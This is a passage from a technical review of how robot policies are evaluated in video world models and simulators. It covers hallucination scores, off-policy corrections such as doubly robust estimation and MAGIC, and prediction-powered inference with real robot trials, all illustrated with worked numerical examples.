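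Mei and colleagues instead add a small network, called a probe, to a single video model. The probe uses the model's internal features to predict, for each small part of the compressed video, the probability that the error is below a chosen limit. They train the probe with the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the part was accurate and 0 if not. The average penalty is lowest when q matches the actual fraction of accurate parts. If 70% of similar parts are accurate, predicting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while predicting 1 gives 0.30.

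On held-out robot videos, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the parts with 70% confidence were accurate. But a probe that gave every part the average confidence would also pass this test. Confidence should also be lower where errors are larger, but its correlation with error was modest, at −0.37 for a probe with one fixed error limit and −0.17 for one that accepts any limit. The probe marked some striking errors, such as a carrot that appeared from nowhere in the gripper. It also marked uncertain regions in 50 real episodes with unfamiliar lighting, objects or backgrounds, although Mei and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

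*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to give each eight-frame clip a single hallucination score. To create training examples, the method replays recorded actions in a video model, compares the generated clips with the real video on object appearance, depth and movement, and adds a measure of image quality. Once trained, the network scores clips without the real video, using the generated clip, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the episode.

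People labelled 50 LIBERO clips and found hallucinations in 18 of them. The network gave a randomly chosen hallucinated clip a higher score than one without hallucinations 94% of the time (95% interval 86% to 99%). Image quality alone did worse than chance, because the hallucinated clips tended to look better. This test measures only whether the scores rank clips correctly, so a score of 0.3 can't be read as a 30% chance that the clip is wrong.

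When a policy trains in the video model, HaWMPO uses the average hallucination score H to reduce the reward R:

R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

At α = 0.3, training with the score raised the final success rate from 69.2% to 77.2% on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on its Object tasks, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on the Goal tasks. At α = 1, the Goal result rose to 66.2%, so the best penalty again depended on the task. In 40 trials on a real G1 robot, the new policy succeeded 32 times, compared with 29 for a policy from WoVR and 27 for the original, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

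A formula like this would distort an evaluation in the same way as MOPO's penalty. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a success would count as only 0.85, while a false failure would still count as 0. The score is better suited to deciding which rollouts to set aside. *SC3-Eval* (2026) does something similar during policy evaluation, without needing an ensemble. It stops a rollout when the video model's predictions are no longer consistent with one another.

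A team that stops rollouts must still decide how to count them. Suppose it stops 40 of 100 rollouts, and 48 of the remaining 60 succeed. Leaving out the stopped ones gives a success rate of 0.80. But rollouts probably become unreliable most often during difficult contact, where the policy is also most likely to fail, so 0.80 may be too high. The rate is 0.48 if all 40 count as failures and 0.88 if they all count as successes.

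## Can real trials correct a biased model?

An uncertainty score can flag doubtful rollouts, but a team needs real outcomes to measure how far the scores from the remaining rollouts are from the truth. On three block-stacking tasks with a real arm, Deng and colleagues found that the success rates from three video world models were off by an average of 10%, 18% and 25% of the true rates. A team can try to correct such errors with episodes already logged from other policies, or with new trials of the policy being evaluated.

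### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator of Jiang and Li starts from the model's prediction and adds a correction for its errors on logged episodes. Let ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ) be the importance ratio at step t, where π is the target policy and β the behaviour policy. Q̂(s, a) is the total reward that the model predicts after action a in state s, and V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the target policy's actions. For each logged episode, the calculation runs backwards from the last step:

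Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · ( rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) )

D is zero after the episode ends, and the average of D₀ over all episodes is the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong. The behaviour policy chooses action a with probability β(a | s), so the average of ρQ̂ in state s is

Σ β(a | s) · [π(a | s) / β(a | s)] · Q̂(s, a) = Σ π(a | s) · Q̂(s, a) = V̂(s)

The model's two terms, V̂ and −ρQ̂, therefore cancel on average, whatever the model predicts. This leaves step-wise importance sampling, which is correct on average if the action probabilities are correct.

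For example, suppose a robot grips a cup either firmly, which succeeds 90% of the time, or loosely, which succeeds 40% of the time. The logged policy chose each grip half the time, and the target policy grips firmly 80% of the time, so its true success rate is 0.80. A model that predicts success rates of 70% for a firm grip and 60% for a loose one estimates the target policy's success rate at 0.68. The ratios of target to logged probability are 1.6 for a firm grip and 0.4 for a loose one, and the real success rates differ from the model's by +0.2 and −0.2. The correction is therefore 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average, which brings the estimate to 0.80.

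The wrong model also reduces the variance per episode, from 0.54 with importance sampling alone to 0.17. A perfect model would lower it only to 0.13, because the grip's outcome is still random. Jiang and Li point out that the variance can stay large even with perfect predictions if rewards or state changes are very random. They also require the model to be fitted to different episodes from those used for the correction. Otherwise, the model may have fitted the outcomes of the correction episodes, and its errors on them would look too small.

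### MAGIC

When the ratios are very noisy, a slightly wrong model can be more accurate than an unbiased correction. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) introduces MAGIC, a method that uses the data to choose how much to correct. MAGIC computes several estimates of the policy's value. One uses only the model, and another is a doubly robust estimate with normalised weights. The rest use importance weights for the first j steps of an episode and the model for the remainder, each with a different j.

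MAGIC then takes a weighted average of these estimates, choosing the weights that minimise the estimated squared bias plus variance. It estimates the variance from the spread across episodes. The bias is harder to estimate because the true value is unknown, so Thomas and Brunskill calculate a 90% confidence interval around the doubly robust estimate and treat an estimate's distance from this interval as its bias.

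Suppose the model predicts 0.68 with a standard error of 0.02, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10. The interval around the doubly robust estimate runs from 0.64 to 0.96 and contains the model's prediction, so MAGIC estimates the model's bias as zero. If MAGIC blended only these two estimates and their errors were independent, it would give the model about 96% of the weight. With 100 times as much data, the interval might run from 0.784 to 0.816. MAGIC would then estimate the model's bias as about 0.10 and give the model only about 1% of the weight.

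Thomas and Brunskill tested MAGIC on four small problems, each with only a handful of states. It generally matched or beat the better of the two methods it combines. It did best of all on a problem that hides part of the state early in the episode and reveals it later, because it could use importance weights for the early steps and the model for the later ones.

### Reweighting the model's own rollouts

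Another approach is to keep the model's rollouts but give more weight to the realistic ones. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from generated ones. Each pair of training examples shares a logged state and action, and only the next state differs. If the classifier gives a transition probability c of being real, and the training set is half real and half generated, the transition's weight is

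w = c / (1 − c)

A transition that looks 20% likely to be real gets a weight of 0.25. The weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of its steps. The method doesn't need action probabilities, because it corrects the model's dynamics and the target policy already chooses the actions.

Grover and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots with 100-step rollouts.

| Robot | True value | Model's estimate | Estimate after reweighting |
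|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 36.7 | 100.4 | 25.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 241.7 | 204.0 | 217.8 |
| HumanoidStandup | 14,170 | 8,417 | 9,372 |

Reweighting reduced the error by 83% for the swimmer, 37% for the half-cheetah and 17% for the humanoid. It also raised the standard error for the humanoid from 28 to 375, because a few rollouts with large weights dominated the average.

Reweighting can't add outcomes that the model never generates. If the cup never slips in any generated video, no choice of weights will produce a slip. Grover and colleagues also note that generated images often contain small visual flaws that let a classifier identify them as generated with near certainty. A video rollout with such a flaw, like a blurry table edge, could therefore get a tiny weight even if it shows the right outcome.

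*Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation* (Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) instead applies an older idea, reweighting single states and actions, to a simulator's rollouts. If a simulated arm spends 10% of its time near the table's edge and the real arm would spend 15% there, rewards near the edge should count 1.5 times as much. The method has to estimate the 15%, because nobody has run the target policy on the real arm.

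Their method finds these ratios in two stages. It first estimates how often each situation occurs in the target policy's simulated rollouts relative to the real log. This is fairly easy because samples from both are available. It then uses the real transitions in the log to adjust the simulator's visit frequencies until they are consistent with real dynamics, which means that the policy's arrivals in any region of states must balance its departures, after allowing for starting states and discounting. Neither stage uses the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

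Katdare and colleagues tested the method on a Kinova arm. People steered the arm by remote control to collect data, and the target policy was a standard controller that moved it to a chosen position. Averaged over ten positions, the method's squared error was about 60% lower than that of the simulator alone. The simulator alone was more accurate than three older density-ratio methods that used only the logged data. But the task was to move the arm through free space, with no objects to grasp. Katdare and colleagues also report that the method needs good coverage, has high variance and becomes less accurate as the simulator's dynamics depart from the real ones.

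### Why these corrections suit robot logs poorly

The doubly robust estimator and MAGIC require the probability of each logged action, which robot datasets usually lack. For their real-arm tests, Deng and colleagues combined 150 human-steered episodes with 100 from a trained policy, and the probability of a person choosing one arm movement over another is unknown.

A team could train a network to imitate the operators and use its probabilities instead, but small errors multiply over an episode. If the estimated probability is 2% too high at each of 500 steps, the episode's weight is about 20,000 times too small. The estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, unless the model happens to be right.

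Continuous actions make the ratios noisy even when the probabilities are known. Suppose both policies draw the movements of seven joints from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the target policy's means differ from the behaviour policy's by half a standard deviation per joint. The variance of the weights is about 5 after one step and 40 million after ten. If the behaviour policy is deterministic, the ratios are undefined for any action it wouldn't choose, and Thomas and Brunskill's guarantee doesn't cover most deterministic behaviour policies.

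The two reweighting methods do not need action probabilities, but the classifier's weights still multiply over long episodes, and density ratios have not yet been proven on camera images. All four methods also need good coverage.

### Prediction-powered inference

New trials of the target policy avoid these problems. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many predictions with a few reliable measurements. In astronomy, for example, a vision model can classify a huge number of galaxies while people classify a small sample. Researchers can then use the model's errors on that sample to correct the overall count.

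For a robot policy, the method has four steps:

1. Draw many starting scenes from the conditions in which the robot will work, and run the policy from them in the model.
2. Draw a smaller random set of scenes from the same conditions, and run the policy from each one both in the model and on the real robot.
3. For each of these matched pairs, subtract the model's score from the real outcome.
4. Add the average difference to the average score from step 1.

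If f is the model's score and Y is the real outcome, the estimate is

V̂ = average of f over N rollouts + average of (Y − f) over n matched pairs

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, a prediction plus a correction for its average error. But the real trials come from the target policy itself, so every importance weight is 1, however long the episode, and the team doesn't need action probabilities. Any average bias in the model appears in both the prediction and the correction, and cancels.

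Suppose 1,000 model rollouts succeed 70% of the time. In 50 matched pairs, the model rollout succeeds 33 times and the real robot succeeds 25 times. The model therefore overestimates the success rate by 16 percentage points on these pairs, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 16 = 54%.

How precise this is depends on how often the model and the robot disagree on individual pairs:

standard error² = variance of f / N + variance of (Y − f) / n

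The model shows eight more successes than the robot achieves, so it is wrong on at least eight pairs. It could be wrong on more, if it also shows some failures where the robot succeeds and these are offset by extra false successes. The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 50%, with a standard error of 7.1 percentage points.

| Pairs the model gets wrong | False successes | False failures | Standard error | Equivalent number of real trials |
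|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.054 | 86 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.067 | 56 |
| 14 | 11 | 3 | 0.073 | 47 |

The corrected estimate is 54% in every row. With eight wrong pairs, using the model helps as much as 36 extra trials would. With 12, using the model is barely better than ignoring it, and with 14 it is worse. More rollouts would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would lower the standard error in the first row only from 0.054 to 0.052.

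A model can therefore estimate average success rates well and still be useless for this purpose. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) compares a video model with real outcomes for seven policies in 15 sessions each. The model's success rates were off by only 4.76 percentage points on average. But its reported accuracy corresponds to a model that reproduced 3 of 9 real successes and showed 7 of 96 real failures as successes. The 6 missed successes and 7 false ones nearly cancel, which leaves 10 generated successes against 9 real ones. If a single policy had this pattern of errors, the team would need about 58% more real trials with the correction than without it to reach the same standard error.

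One remedy, called control variates, is to multiply the model's scores by a factor between 0 and 1 so that a weak model has less influence. With 12 wrong pairs, the best factor is about 0.58, which lowers the standard error from 0.067 to 0.060. But the team has to estimate the factor from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested a version of this method and found that its confidence intervals could become less reliable as they added simulations, so they used the unscaled correction, with intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

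### SureSim's test on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tested their method, SureSim, with a physics simulator, ManiSkill3, rather than a video world model. They evaluated two policies on a Franka arm. One was a diffusion policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, which they tested on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy, further trained to put seven kinds of object into a box.

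They gathered about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The additional simulations used objects from a library of more than 2,100 virtual ones. Each attempt could earn partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. Because tiny differences in position can change the outcome, they averaged each simulated score over 20 starting positions within a small square around the real one.

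Each analysis used 60 matched pairs and was repeated on 100 random samples of the real data. The table shows how many real trials the method saved compared with using real trials alone to get the same interval width.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between matched scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
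| π0, three positions | −0.05 | None |

Adding 700 simulations reduced the average width of a 90% interval for the diffusion policy from 0.187 to 0.16. For π0 with four positions, the benefit levelled off after about 500.

The two π0 results differ only in the range of starting positions. The fourth position was harder than the others both in reality and in the simulator, and when Badithela and colleagues left it out, the correlation disappeared. The simulator couldn't predict which objects π0 would fail on from the easier positions. A crude model may therefore save trials for a team whose tests vary widely in difficulty, but a team whose tests are about equally hard needs a model that predicts individual outcomes.

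Savings of 20 to 25% are modest given the work of building the simulation. The team can at least use the matched pairs to check easily whether the large simulation is worth running. If the differences Y − f vary more than the real outcomes do, the team can skip it and report the real trials alone.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses prediction-powered inference to evaluate robot policies, but it rebuilds each scene from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting.

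### What the guarantee requires

The confidence interval is valid however bad the model is, but only for the conditions the team sampled in its real trials. If the robot will work in many kitchens but every real trial takes place in one laboratory, the interval covers only the success rate in that laboratory. The team also has to choose the trials at random. If operators skip difficult scenes, the estimate will be too high, and running more rollouts in the model cannot reveal the error.

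The additional rollouts need starting scenes from the same conditions too. Suppose the model predicts success on 66% of scenes like those in the real trials, but on 70% of the additional scenes because they are slightly easier. The corrected estimate is then 4 points too high. Badithela and colleagues faced this problem because their additional objects came from a different collection. They removed objects with no real counterpart in category or shape, which makes the two collections similar but not identical.

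Each policy also needs its own real trials, because a model's bias can differ between policies and a correction for one may be wrong for another. Testing 20 checkpoints with 50 trials each would take 1,000 trials. If the team first used the uncorrected model to pick three checkpoints, it would need only 150. The optimizer's curse would still inflate the winning checkpoint's corrected score.

### Matched trials with a video world model

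Badithela and colleagues leave video world models to future work. These models suit the method better than physics simulators in one respect, because a photograph of the real scene is enough to start a matched rollout. The additional rollouts can start from photographs of other real scenes. Taking those photographs is less work than running robot trials, although someone still has to arrange the scenes.

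The model rollouts in the pairs have to be generated the same way as the additional rollouts. Tu and colleagues had 90 matched sessions per policy, but their model replayed actions that the policy had already carried out on the robot. Additional scenes have no recorded actions to replay, so the policy would have to act in a closed loop with the model. A correction measured on replays could be wrong for closed-loop rollouts.

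The labels on the real outcomes also have to be accurate. If the same lenient judge labels both the generated and the real videos, subtracting the scores corrects for differences between the videos but leaves the judge's bias in the estimate. In Deng and colleagues' real-arm tests, an automatic judge without additional training agreed with human labels on only 83.3% of episodes. A person can label every real outcome when there are 50 trials.

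### Stopping early or improving the model

A team doesn't have to fix the number of real trials in advance. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) build intervals for the success rate from imaginary bets. For each possible rate, say 40%, a gambler bets on the real trials one by one, at odds that would be fair if 40% were correct. If the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If the gambler does so, the team can reject 40%. The rates that the team hasn't rejected form a 95% interval.

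Simulated results help the gambler choose the bets, and the method shifts trust between simulators as real outcomes arrive. Bad simulators can make the interval wide but not invalid, and the team can stop after any trial. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, 2026) applied an earlier version of the method to a real arm's pick-and-place accuracy, using artificial probability distributions instead of a simulator.

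Real trials can also improve the model itself. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) tests a video world model on rollouts of up to 40 seconds. Before fine-tuning on real data, the model tended to underestimate how often policies succeed. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between its estimates and real success rates to 0.87, across a policy and an improved version of it. The benefit of fine-tuning can carry over to later policies, whereas a correction applies to only one.

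A team can't safely use the same trials for both fine-tuning and correction, because a fine-tuned model will probably make fewer errors on its training episodes than on new ones. Suppose a team with 50 trials uses 25 for fine-tuning and 25 for matched pairs. To reach the standard error of 0.054 from the earlier example, the fine-tuned model could be wrong on only about 7% of pairs, compared with 16% for the original model, even if it had no average bias left. For a single policy, a team would therefore often do better to use all its trials for the correction. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the team will later evaluate many similar policies.
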